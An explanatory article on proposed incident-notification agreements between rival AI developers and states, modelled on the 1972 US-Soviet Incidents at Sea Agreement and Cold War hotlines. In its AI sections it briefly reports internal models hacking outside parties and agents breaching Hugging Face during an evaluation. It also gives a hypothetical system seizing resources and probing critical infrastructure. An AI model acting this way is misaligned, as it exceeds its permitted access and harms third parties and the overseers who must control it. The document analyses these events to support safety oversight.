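# Incidents-at-Sea Style Agreements Between Rival Frontier AI Developers

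## What is being proposed, and why the comparison is with navies

An Incidents-at-Sea style agreement for artificial intelligence would commit rival developers, or the states behind them, to tell each other about accidents and dangerous discoveries while they continue to compete. Its model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow in May 1972. That agreement set rules for warships and aircraft meeting on or over the high seas. Under it, the two hostile navies exchanged information about collisions and met every year to review what had gone wrong, without either giving up any ships. Since 2020, American and Chinese writers have proposed applying part of the arrangement to AI. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as ABC News (2026) reported in *China and the US agree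 to set up a new AI safety channel*.

### Two navies that would not disarm

Before the mid-1960s, the Soviet vessels that bumped into American ones were often unarmed intelligence gatherers, so a collision was unlikely to turn into a fight. An Air University review of naval historian David Winkler's book on the subject describes how warships began bumping into each other as the Soviet fleet grew. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Winkler blamed the Soviet build-up after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and the American war in Vietnam, which brought the two fleets close together.

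On 10 May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker and a Soviet destroyer collided in the Sea of Japan. TIME magazine likened the encounter to a game of chicken, with the Soviet ship coming within 50 feet. The magazine apparently misnamed the Soviet ship, and the Australian Naval Institute's *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision* suggests that the mistake came from US Navy and Defense Department press releases.

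The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Their agreement was meant to reduce the chance that a collision or a mock attack would lead to shooting that neither government had ordered. It did not change the size, weapons or structure of either fleet, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists.

That modesty is much of the attraction for people who work on AI. Arms limits need something to count, such as the tonnage limited by the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, which argues for talking to Beijing but signing nothing, objects that AI offers no equivalent, because a research program that keeps to a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it. The objection is much weaker against an agreement on the 1972 pattern, which caps nothing. It still applies in part, because a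 party that reports its accidents honestly damages its reputation and perhaps gives away secrets, while a party that keeps quiet avoids both.

### The same problem among AI developers

Frontier developers, or labs, are the small number of companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. They include OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. These companies build similar systems and face similar problems. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked outside parties, and they paused training on their new models until they had strengthened their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

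Disclosure of that kind goes against a developer's interest. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) describes a collective action problem in which a developer that publishes its failures suffers for it, and suffers more if its competitors stay silent, because customers then see accidents only at that company. Each company therefore keeps its accidents to itself, and the others are free to repeat them. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures, describes a legal motive as well. A person suing for damages must establish a harm, and a company that catalogs its own incidents creates a record of harms. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still lists the lack of information sharing among frontier developers as a gap to close.

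States have strategic reasons not to share safety knowledge with rivals. During the Cold War, however, the United States considered it worthwhile to help the Soviet Union with permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats this as a precedent for AI but warns that helping a rival with safety may also help it advance.

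It is risky for states not to communicate, because one may mistake another's malfunction for an attack. A destroyer may swerve across another's bow because it was ordered to or because its helmsman steered badly. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies center in Beijing, expects the same ambiguity in AI, where governments may find it harder to tell a technical failure from a deliberate act.

### Incidents, near misses, findings and notices

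An incident is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm or escapes the limits its developer set, or in which someone steals its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) discusses one example, in which agents running on OpenAI models breached Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models, during an internal evaluation. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did no serious harm. If a firewall had stopped those agents before they reached anyone else's systems, OpenAI would have had a near miss.

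A dangerous finding is the discovery, through testing or research, that a model has a hazardous capability or that a safeguard fails, even if no event has occurred. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) gives the example of the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, which tested 18 language models across seven areas of risk in July 2025 and found biological and chemical risks in most of them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the large developers, has a similar category called "capabilities of concern", which includes help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and the ability of a model to act on its own.

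A notice is a message in which one party tells another about an incident, a near miss or a dangerous finding. The channel is the standing arrangement of people, equipment and rules that carries it. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, gives a hypothetical example in which an American autonomous craft malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military notifies its Chinese counterpart that the craft's behavior is unintended. A notice differs from a report that a regulator demands. Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, choose the word "notification" over "reporting" because their channel would be voluntary.

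Such agreements are a type of confidence-building measure, which rivals use to lower the risk of accident or misreading without limiting their forces or capabilities. The usual example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed on in June 1963. Horowitz and Scharre (2021), in *AI and International Stability*, distinguish these measures from arms control, in which states agree not to develop, field or use certain weapons.

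### From military drones to frontier models

The early proposals concerned weapons. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in China's People's Liberation Army, cited the 1972 agreement as an example for the United States and China to follow on subjects including military AI. In September, Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) argued in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* for confidence-building measures to manage the risks of military AI. In January 2021 Horowitz and Scharre, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modeled on the naval one.

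They worried that an autonomous ship or aircraft would follow its programming even where a human officer would have held back, and that the other side could not tell whether a shot was ordered or caused by a fault. They therefore proposed that states agree on rules of the road for such machines, share information about deployments in disputed areas, and consult each other when questions arose, possibly over a hotline. Ideally the rules would enforce themselves, because breaking them would hurt the violator. Horowitz and Scharre also saw how such rules could fail. In the First World War, a submarine could obey the old law on capturing merchant ships only by surfacing, which exposed it to attack, and the rules broke down. They also noted that incidents between American and Chinese forces continued despite the agreements on air and sea encounters that the two countries signed in 1998 and 2014.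 The think tank's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) later took up confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific.

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) moved the discussion from weapons to foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers train on vast amounts of data and then adapt to many tasks. The paper grew out of a workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab hosted, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft helped write it. It proposes six measures, starting with crisis hotlines and incident sharing, and says that either labs or governments could carry them out. The workshop participants did not settle which model behaviors count as an incident, what would induce anyone to join, or how to get accurate reports while respecting intellectual property and users'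 privacy.

The shift to frontier models also removed an advantage that Horowitz and Scharre had counted on. They observed that other states can watch what a drone does, even though nobody can read its code from outside. Both crews know when their ships collide, but often only the developer knows when a model misbehaves in the developer's own test environment. An agreement about frontier models therefore depends far more on notices from the parties than the naval agreement did.

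Ruhl made the idea more specific. He modeled his proposal on the 1963 hotline and a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, and mentioned the naval agreement only as something others had built on. His hotline would cover both civilian and military systems. In one of his scenarios, China learns that a lab in a third country has trained a highly advanced system that is accumulating resources on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, and the two powers have perhaps minutes to act together. He also suggested that each side might tell the other about major training runs.

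By 2026 the proposals had split over how much to disclose. In *Foreign Affairs* that April, Knight and Singer proposed that the two countries share their methods of looking for risks but withhold the specifics of what they find. Their Cold War precedent is nuclear safety technology, and they do not use the 1972 agreement. Taken strictly, their rule would exclude most notices of dangerous findings, because such a notice conveys the finding itself. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would have the countries disclose more. They use a different naval model, the 1998 US-China Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which Horowitz and Scharre had cited with some caution. In their dialogue, the two countries would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, establish procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and review incidents afterwards.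 These four functions include the notice and review in the 1972 agreement, but not the rules of conduct that took up most of its text.

### Between governments and between companies

Two versions of the proposal have developed side by side. One is an agreement between the United States and China, which both fear escalation, or a dangerous model in the hands of terrorists or criminals. Elmgren and Koh would limit it to these two countries and to shared dangers such as malfunction, loss of control and theft by third parties. They would leave attacks that one state has clearly made on the other to separate channels.

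Agreements between companies have their own precedents. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended that developers share more about their incidents, including through common databases. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* proposed anonymous disclosure to a trusted third party, in effect a clearing house that removes identifying details before passing a notice on. The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. More recently, Channel Dive reported that an alliance of more than 100 technology companies and other organizations had proposed an exchange for security incidents involving AI agents. Companies mostly fear a failure that a competitor has already seen and could have warned them about, but they are reluctant to share their own incidents because they could lose customers, face lawsuits or breach competition law.

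The two versions depend on each other. A government can give notice of an accident inside a private lab only if it learns of the accident, and Elmgren and Koh concede that domestic incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries. Before the September talks, Washington also floated a hybrid in which American and Chinese labs would be asked to police themselves and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report cited by the Center for American Progress. The Center thought self-policing was too weak after the events of July.

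### Four tests for a workable agreement

Either kind of agreement has to pass four tests: the parties use it, it protects their secrets, it is lawful, and it survives bad relations.

Use is the easiest to overlook, because signing an agreement looks like success. Ruhl warned that a hotline achieves nothing unless both sides pick it up, and China has not answered American calls in past crises. Elmgren and Koh propose sending routine traffic through the channel so that the people at each end know one another before anything goes wrong.

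The sources disagree about whether rivals can share safety work without giving away what makes their systems perform better. Shoker and colleagues treat safety and performance as separate lines of research, so that rivals can cooperate on the first and hold back the second. Horowitz and Scharre are more wary, because a military that tests its AI better also fields AI that works better. They note that a state would have to judge whether a rival's reliable systems or its accident-prone ones are the greater danger. Both views are probably right, but about different kinds of notice. A warning that a certain trick defeats a common safety filter reveals little about how anyone builds models, while an account of how a new training method produced an unexpected capability may reveal a great deal. Removing the method from that account could leave the recipient with nothing to act on.

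The legal test matters mostly for companies. Competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other about prices, output, product plans and release dates, and a warning about an unreleased model can easily reveal that the model exists and roughly when it will ship. After the July incidents, Anthropic called for a mechanism to coordinate the pace of AI development, which is more ambitious than exchanging notices. The first quality it asked for was that the mechanism be "lawful". Liability matters as well, since a notice written to help a competitor may end up as evidence in court.

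The naval agreement has been through half a century of bad relations. American and Russian delegations toasted its fortieth anniversary with vodka in 2012. Ten years later, with Russia at war in Ukraine, nobody expected a celebration, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022). Knight and Singer want talks on AI risk kept apart from the ups and downs of the wider relationship, though this is hard to arrange. Elmgren and Koh would put the channel in civilian agencies, because military contacts are especially likely to suffer when political relations worsen. The 1972 agreement, by contrast, ran between the two navies themselves. In 1983 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, called it "a good example of functional navy-to-navy process", as the Federation of American Scientists records.

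## How the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement works and how well it worked

The USS Walker collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in May 1967, causing only dents and damaged guardrails. The reaction in Washington was more dangerous. Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, said that future guidance to American captains should include the possible use of weapons. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the Soviet Navy's commander, replied that it was "not hard to imagine" what might happen if warships began shooting at each other when they collided. Griffiths (2010), who recounts the exchange in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*, thinks the collisions were probably accidents, since many captains in the expanding Soviet fleet had little practice handling ships at close quarters.

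A year later, a Soviet bomber made several close passes over the aircraft carrier USS Essex. It crashed into the Norwegian Sea while attempting another, killing its whole crew. By then the two sides had been harassing each other for nearly a decade, according to *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012).

Chai, a Taiwanese naval officer, sorts the incidents by type in *Application of INCSEA Principles to the Taiwan Strait* (2003). Ships forced each other into sudden turns, often during refueling or carrier operations. Pilots flew low over decks. Live-fire exercises endangered ships that had not been warned. Crews shone searchlights onto the other side's bridges or aimed guns, missile launchers and fire-control radars at its ships. A captain targeted by a fire-control radar has to guess quickly whether the other crew is practicing or about to fire.

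Some of this was policy, since governments used their fleets to send signals and both navies wanted to see how the other performed. But Chai also finds some support for the view that "peppery ship captains" caused incidents more than political leaders did, since a commander at sea can provoke his counterpart without asking anyone. This matters because an agreement between two navies can restrain a captain more easily than it can restrain his government.

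### Two rounds of talks

In the late 1940s and 1950s, the two governments exchanged notes over attacks on aircraft and aired their grievances at the United Nations, with mixed results, according to Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*. The talks that began in Moscow in October 1971 needed only two nine-day rounds to reach an agreement. The second round was held in Washington in May 1972, days before President Nixon left for a summit in Moscow. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes the speed to naval staffs holding a practical discussion away from political attention.

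The two sides disagreed mainly about distance. The Soviets wanted the text to state how close a ship or aircraft could come, while the Americans wanted general rules of conduct. The Soviets gave way in return for a promise that the two sides could revisit the question, as Moss recounts in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*. They never settled it. In 2016 the chairman of the Russian parliament's defense committee, a former commander of the Black Sea Fleet, was still complaining that the agreement specified no distance of approach.

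John Warner, the US Navy secretary, signed the agreement with Gorshkov on 25 May 1972. It was one of nearly a dozen agreements at the summit, and the ones limiting nuclear missiles and missile defenses overshadowed it.

### What the articles require

Article II obliges captains to observe the letter and spirit of the international regulations for preventing collisions, which sailors call the rules of the road. More than thirty countries had adopted a common set of such rules by 1864. The International Maritime Organization adopted the modern version five months after the Moscow summit, but it did not take effect until 1977. Pedrozo reads Article II as a commitment by both navies not to undermine the new version before it took effect.

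Under Article III, the basic duty of ships is "remaining well clear to avoid risk of collision" (Raynova, 2016, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*). A ship near the other side's formation must not hinder its movements, and formations must not maneuver in marked merchant shipping lanes. Ships must also keep clear of any ship that is launching aircraft or taking on supplies. The article bans simulated attacks, launching objects toward passing ships and shining lights on their bridges.

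The agreement still allows a surveillance ship to follow the other navy's ships, as long as it stays far enough away to avoid a collision and does not hinder or endanger the ship it is watching. It regulates surveillance because neither navy would have accepted a ban.

Article IV applies the same approach to aircraft. Pilots must use great caution when approaching the other side's ships and planes. They may not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.

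Ships in sight of each other must signal what they are doing, using either the standard international code or extra signals that the two navies have agreed on. A US Navy instruction of November 2008 gives a table of the extra signals, and *Incidents at Sea* (2009) from the Federation of American Scientists lists a few of them. "UY2" means that a ship is preparing for missile exercises, "TX2" means that it is monitoring pollution, and "ZL3" means that a signal was received but not understood.

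Article VI requires each side to give notice, normally three to five days ahead, of any action that could endanger ships or aircraft. The notices go out through the ordinary international warning services for mariners and pilots, so a navy planning a missile test warns everyone in the area at once and does not need to notify its rival separately.

Under the remaining provisions, the two countries exchange incident reports and hold a yearly review. The reports go through the naval attachés, the officers each country posts to its embassy in the other's capital.

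In a protocol of 22 May 1973, each side promised not to make simulated attacks on the other's non-military ships, filling a gap that the first meetings had exposed. Some accounts say the protocol extended the whole agreement to merchant vessels, but the Federation of American Scientists' summary mentions only this pledge.

### From complaint to yearly review

To document a complaint, crews photograph or film the encounter and keep their charts, navigation logs and machinery records. The complaining navy sends its report to the other side's attaché well before the annual meeting, which gives the accused navy time to investigate. Both delegations arrive with a set agenda and expect no surprises. The agreement has no court or penalties. The delegations go through the records, and according to Chai the side at fault usually admits it and takes steps to correct the problem.

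Much depended on the tone of the first review, in Washington in May 1973. Vice Admiral Blackie Weinel, who led the American delegation, told his officers not to brag, to listen as much as they talked and to accept that the Russians might be right. Although a meeting about safety was an obvious chance to gather intelligence, he ordered them to "take no interest whatsoever in any kinds of secrets", even if the Soviets were building seventeen aircraft carriers.

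*Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) describes how the trust started. The Soviet delegation's luggage had missed a connection in New York. When Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev angrily asked where it was, Weinel, for reasons he never understood, falsely answered that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev ordered breakfast and spent the rest of the visit telling people that Weinel was an honest man.

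### Why the navies designed it this way

The agreement was deliberately managed by naval officers instead of career diplomats, which the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) calls one secret of its success. Officers of both navies shared a vocabulary and customs, and they could usually agree on what good seamanship looked like even when their governments agreed on little else. They also had a clear interest in making the agreement work. Chai points out that a navy has far fewer ships than an army has vehicles, so each ship is expensive to lose.

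The general wording is harder to judge. A fixed distance is easy to check, but a captain may treat it as permission to come exactly that close. A rule to stay "well clear" lets captains allow for weather, speed and the type of ship, but it relies on both captains judging these in much the same way. Chai doubts that the navies of Taiwan and China could do so, because both had long been isolated from other navies. He suggests more detailed articles, and minimum distances for sensitive waters. Moss thinks the Americans should reconsider the general wording too. Radar and satellite positioning now make distances easy to measure, and American captains have a duty to defend their ships against "demonstrated hostile intent", which is hard to judge when an aircraft approaches at deck height.

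The two navies also avoided publicity. Because the agreement was not a treaty, the US Senate never debated it. The annual meetings were private, so delegates had little reason to make speeches. But outsiders know only what officials and retired officers have chosen to tell them, which makes it hard to count incidents.

The agreement's largest omission is submerged submarines. Article III requires surface ships to show signals when they exercise with submarines below the surface, but nothing governs how submarines behave toward each other underwater. Smith says that the United States insisted on leaving out such rules. The reason was apparently secrecy. Elliot Richardson, who led the American delegation to the United Nations conference on the law of the sea, wrote in 1980 that missile submarines depend on secrecy to survive and need complete freedom of movement to stay hidden. UNIDIR's *Maritime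 Security*, a United Nations research volume from the early 1990s, quotes him.

### Counting the incidents

The usual evidence that the agreement worked is a fall from more than 100 incidents a year to about 40. Both numbers are less reliable than their frequent repetition suggests. Chai takes them from a 1985 article by Sean Lynn-Jones in the journal *International Security*, which relied on newspaper reports of what Navy Secretary John Lehman had said. Pedrozo gives the same numbers but dates the fall almost a decade earlier, to two years after the agreement took effect. Winkler's book on the subject contains a longer list, with some 250 hostile encounters according to a review for the Naval Historical Foundation.

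| Period | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1960s | Over 100 a year | "Serious" incidents | Chai |
| Two years after the agreement took effect | 40 a year | Incidents, with no definition given | Pedrozo |
| June 1982 to June 1983 | About 40 | "Potentially dangerous" incidents | Chai, from Lehman |
| 1945 to 2016 | Some 250 in all | Adversarial encounters involving US ships and aircraft | Naval Historical Foundation |

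These figures cannot all be measuring the same thing. Three years at the rate given for the late 1960s would produce more incidents than Winkler lists for all of 1945 to 2016. Pedrozo's date is probably a mistake, since Lehman's count has specific start and end months and two identical falls are unlikely. Even Chai compares "serious" incidents in one decade with "potentially dangerous" ones in another. The true fall was larger than it looks if the later label is looser, but smaller if the American navy had become less inclined to report minor harassment.

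The counts also come only from the American side, and the US Navy decided what was an incident. A Soviet tally would surely have included things the Americans considered routine, such as American fighters approaching Soviet bombers.

Still, incidents almost certainly became less frequent. Lehman repeated in 1985 that they were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, and Winkler describes a substantial drop over the first decade. Pedrozo opposes a similar agreement with China but credits this one with having "all but eliminated" unsafe flying and ship handling between the two navies. That overstates the improvement if 40 potentially dangerous incidents still took place in a single year.

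### Hard cases

The first crisis under the agreement came in October 1973, less than eighteen months after it was signed, when the United States and the Soviet Union backed opposite sides in the Yom Kippur War. The two navies sent a combined total of nearly 150 warships to the eastern Mediterranean, and Pedrozo records no serious incident between them.

Relations were much worse in the spring of 1980. Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan in December, and the American landing ship USS Harlan County was in the Barents Sea watching Soviet anti-submarine exercises. The US Navy alleged six violations of the agreement in eight days and protested to the Soviet attaché in Washington. Two more incidents followed before the end of April. (One ship in one month thus accounted for eight alleged incidents, a fifth of the total that Lehman later gave for a whole year, so the yearly figure must depend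 heavily on where the ships happen to go.)

The annual review was due in Moscow on 12 May, and the chief of naval operations considered postponing it. M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, argued that the Soviets could call a postponement a breach and demand to renegotiate, and that the review existed to deal with violations. The U.S. delegation went but declined the more lavish entertainment. The Soviet officers were rather hurt and repeatedly pointed out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

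The next few meetings were frugal but friendly, and the work continued, as Winkler recounts for the Naval Historical Foundation. Soviet visitors had toured New York in 1979, and in 1981 they visited the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in Virginia. After the 1983 review, Lehman told reporters that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the annual meeting "and those practices stopped". The US Navy also changed its own procedures after the Soviets had complained about how American pilots moved into formation with their bombers.

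On 1 September 1983 the Soviet Union shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007. During the crisis that followed, Soviet ships deliberately harassed the American and Japanese vessels working to recover the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreement's procedure. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, remembered the message as "cut it out", and the Soviets stopped. Another American admiral, Ronald Kurth, found them open and conciliatory about the episode at the 1984 review. The agreement didn't prevent the harassment, but it gave the Americans a way to stop it without sending more warships.

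The rules helped less in March 1984, when a Soviet nuclear submarine collided with the carrier USS Kitty Hawk in the Sea of Japan. The duties in Article III depend on vessels seeing each other and exchanging signals, and a submerged submarine can do neither in the usual way. For this reason, Chai considers accidents with submarines more serious than collisions between surface ships. The gap remained after the Cold War, and in February 1992 an American and a Russian nuclear submarine collided north of Murmansk. The US Navy retired its submarine because of the damage.

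The agreement also did not prevent two Soviet warships from deliberately bumping two American ships in the Black Sea on 12 February 1988. The American ships, the cruiser USS Yorktown and the destroyer USS Caron, were sailing through Soviet territorial waters off Crimea to assert a right of innocent passage, the right of foreign ships to cross a country's coastal waters peacefully. The United States had run such operations against various countries' claims since 1979, reportedly 30 to 40 a year. Griffiths emphasizes that both governments had ordered what their ships did, so good seamanship could not have prevented the contact. The incident also took place in territorial waters, whereas the agreement was written for the high seas.

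Griffiths nonetheless treats it as a success. The captains could talk to each other during the confrontation, so each understood the other's orders, and little damage resulted. Four months later the admirals discussed the incident frankly at their annual meeting and made recommendations to their governments. In September 1989 the two countries signed a joint statement on how they interpreted the law of innocent passage. Moss is less positive, and thinks the statement had more to do with the law of the sea than with the 1972 agreement. The annual meeting arguably helped to end the legal dispute, though it had no power to prevent it.

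### How much credit the agreement deserves

Détente may explain much of the fall in incidents in the 1970s, but it cannot explain why they stayed well below their earlier level in the early 1980s. The two governments signed in 1972 because relations were improving, and fleets whose governments want calm will have fewer collisions with or without an agreement. But if détente were the only cause, the incidents should have come back when relations broke down after 1979. Lehman's count of about 40, from 1982 and 1983, is still less than half the figure for the late 1960s.

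Incidents may have fallen in the first years because the ships met less often, since the Vietnam War had helped to push the two fleets together and the United States withdrew its forces in 1973. That explanation is much less plausible for the 1980s. *Cold War at sea* describes several benign years, followed by changes in American policy and strategy that brought the fleets into greater contact. Their behavior still stayed correct and professional, "with small exceptions". More encounters and fewer incidents would mean that crews were behaving better, but measuring the improvement would require the number of encounters, and the familiar figures include only incidents.

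Better seamanship and better general rules are harder to rule out as explanations. Soviet captains who were inexperienced in 1967 had fifteen years to improve before Lehman's count. The collision regulations that took effect in 1977 applied to all ships, and Admiral Gary Roughead, then chief of US naval operations, argued in 2011 that they made a special agreement with China unnecessary. Chai answers that such regulations address the physical risk of collision but do not require crews to keep their guns and radars pointed away from a rival, and that a mock attack can start a fight without a collision.

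The best evidence that the agreement worked comes from specific complaints. One navy objected to a practice, the other stopped it, and people who were at the meeting credited the meeting with the change. This happened in both directions, and it happened even in 1983, when there was little goodwill between the two countries. *Cold War at sea* likewise finds that the channels between the navies changed behavior more successfully than conventional diplomacy had. However, nearly all the witnesses are American officials and officers who took part, and they had reasons to think well of their own work.

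Soviet motives were also unusual. Captain Edward Melanson, a veteran of the American delegation, thought that the Americans saw the agreement as technical, while the Soviet Navy valued it politically because it set the navy apart from the other Soviet services. Pedrozo agrees that it raised the Soviet Navy's prestige and gave it a relationship with the U.S. Navy that the Red Army lacked. This would help explain why Soviet officers worked so hard to preserve the agreement in 1984. It also means that the Soviet Navy behaved well partly to gain recognition, and a party that already feels recognized, or does not care about recognition, has less reason to do the same.

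On this evidence, the agreement probably caused some of the fall in incidents, though nobody can say how much. There is a considerably stronger case that it helped the two navies deal with the incidents that still occurred.

### Other navies and the meetings since

Other countries copied the agreement. The Soviet Union signed similar ones with Britain in 1986, with France, Canada and Italy in 1989, and with the Netherlands in June 1990, according to UNIDIR. The Dutch agreement supplements the ordinary collision regulations with rules such as keeping formations out of dense shipping. Chai counted eleven Russian agreements by 2003, not including the American one. The Nippon Foundation also lists Germany, Norway, Spain, Greece, Japan and South Korea among the countries that signed, and mentions a separate agreement between Germany and Poland.

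Washington and Moscow themselves extended the idea in 1989 with an agreement on dangerous military activities, which covers land and air forces as well as ships. Russia and Japan revised their 1993 naval agreement in the 2010s. The UK Government (2021) published a protocol that updates Britain's agreement with Russia and adds non-military aircraft to its provisions on non-military ships, although the two countries were on very bad terms by then.

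The American and Russian navies have also kept meeting, with some breaks of several years. A US law restricted military cooperation with Russia after it seized Crimea in 2014, but delegations met in Moscow in June 2016, according to EUCOM's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA*, and in Newport, Rhode Island, in July 2017. Both meetings followed close passes by Russian attack aircraft. In April 2016 they flew low over the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic several times, and in February 2017 one flew within 200 yards of the USS Porter in the Black Sea, at a height of 300 feet and more than 500 knots. Close passes continued after the meetings, and in November 2017 a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol plane.

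U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018) records another round in Moscow on 25 July 2018. U.S. Navy's *Annual INCSEA Consultations* (2021) announced one for 25 May 2021, again in Moscow, on the forty-ninth anniversary of the signing. Russia invaded Ukraine nine months later, and it is unclear whether the two navies have held a review since. In May 2022 Winkler acknowledged that the war could justify withdrawing from the agreements, but pointed out that the negotiators had written them for times of tension.

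## Hotlines and accident notices: when rival states used them and when they did not

The 1972 naval agreement mostly governed crews who could see each other. A government that wants to explain something its rival cannot see clearly, such as a sudden military alert or a reactor accident, needs a way to send a message and some assurance that the right people will read it. Washington and Moscow built such channels between 1963 and 1987, and their officials were still exchanging notices in 2026. Washington and Beijing began building theirs in 1998, but Beijing has not answered in several of the crises they were meant for.

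### The 1963 hotline and its first war

During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its cables home by giving them to a telegraph runner. According to Ruhl, the ambassador later recalled praying that the runner would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct link between their leaders. The agreement, FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), requires each side to keep the link working and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government, but it does not require either side to send or answer messages.

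The Moscow-Washington hotline began as a teletype link that printed written messages. According to Simon and Simon's *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (2017), its designers rejected a telephone because they feared outbursts, hasty decisions and mistranslations. Washington gave Moscow machines that printed the Latin alphabet and received Cyrillic ones, so Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian. Coded messages traveled by cable, with a radio circuit in reserve. Satellite circuits came into service in 1978 and fax machines in 1986, according to FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*.

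The first substantive message arrived on 5 June 1967, the day Israel went to war with its Arab neighbors. The crisis had been building since 12 May, and neither side had used the hotline to head it off. Over the next six days President Lyndon Johnson and Premier Alexei Kosygin exchanged 19 messages. (The official American count is 20, which probably includes a relayed telegram between their foreign ministers.)

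The American hotline operators asked Moscow how to address Kosygin, were told "Comrade Kosygin", and sent Johnson's first message that way. The Russians wondered whether the president was making fun of them. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, later told the story in a hospital interview, recorded in the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

On 8 June the hotline worked as its designers had hoped. Israeli forces torpedoed an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and Johnson sent aircraft to the scene. Soviet commanders could have misread American warplanes flying toward a war zone, so Johnson told Kosygin what had happened and where the planes were going. Kosygin, who had not heard about the attack, passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. Thompson thought the message made a big impression on the Russians.

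The hotline was less useful when the rest of the Soviet government communicated more slowly. On 6 June Johnson proposed a ceasefire with a withdrawal of forces, and Kosygin took more than eight hours to reply. By then the Soviet ambassador at the United Nations had accepted a ceasefire without a withdrawal, a worse result for Moscow's allies. Thompson said the Americans would probably have agreed to the withdrawal as well. Simon and Simon blame slow communication between Moscow and its mission in New York. A deputy foreign minister finally bypassed the delay by calling on an open telephone line.

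On 10 June, as Israel advanced into Syria, Kosygin used the hotline to warn that the Soviet Union would take action, "including military", unless the advance stopped within hours. Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm those words. Johnson replied calmly about forty minutes later, and the two sides exchanged six messages in little more than three hours. The Americans needed to know whether the Israelis were still advancing, but could not establish this. A televised session of the Security Council gave the White House the reassuring news that Israel regarded the ceasefire as in effect.

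Simon and Simon conclude that Moscow saw the hotline as one diplomatic tool among many. They suspect that Soviet officials drafted Kosygin's vague first message before the war began, to buy time. Still, the link let Johnson answer an ultimatum within the hour and left no doubt that he had received it. The two countries used it in ten more known episodes during the Cold War.

### The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents

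The 1963 memorandum left each leader to decide what was worth a message. In September 1971 the two governments agreed on a list of events that required notice, which appears in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*. Each must notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon, and must try to make the weapon harmless. Each must also give notice if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or if something interferes with those systems. Each must give advance notice of any missile test that will go beyond its own territory toward the other country. The agreement created no staff or equipment, and the governments were to send urgent notices over the hotline.

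The duties to report accidents and alarms apply only if the event "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war", and the state that had the accident judges whether it could. A government that catches its own mistake within minutes can easily conclude that there was no such risk.

In November 1979 a training program made American warning computers falsely display a large Soviet missile attack. The story reached the press, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter to complain. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet warning system wrongly reported five American launches, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate the alert. No evidence has emerged that Moscow told Washington about it, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s.

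Notices of missile tests have worked much better. A test has a date and a direction, so there is little to argue about, and the state announcing it doesn't have to admit that anything went wrong.

### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In 1983 a group led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed setting up centers in Washington and Moscow. The centers would watch around the clock for events that might lead to a nuclear incident, stay in contact during a case of nuclear terrorism, and discuss forces and doctrine. Warner had signed the naval agreement as Navy secretary in 1972.

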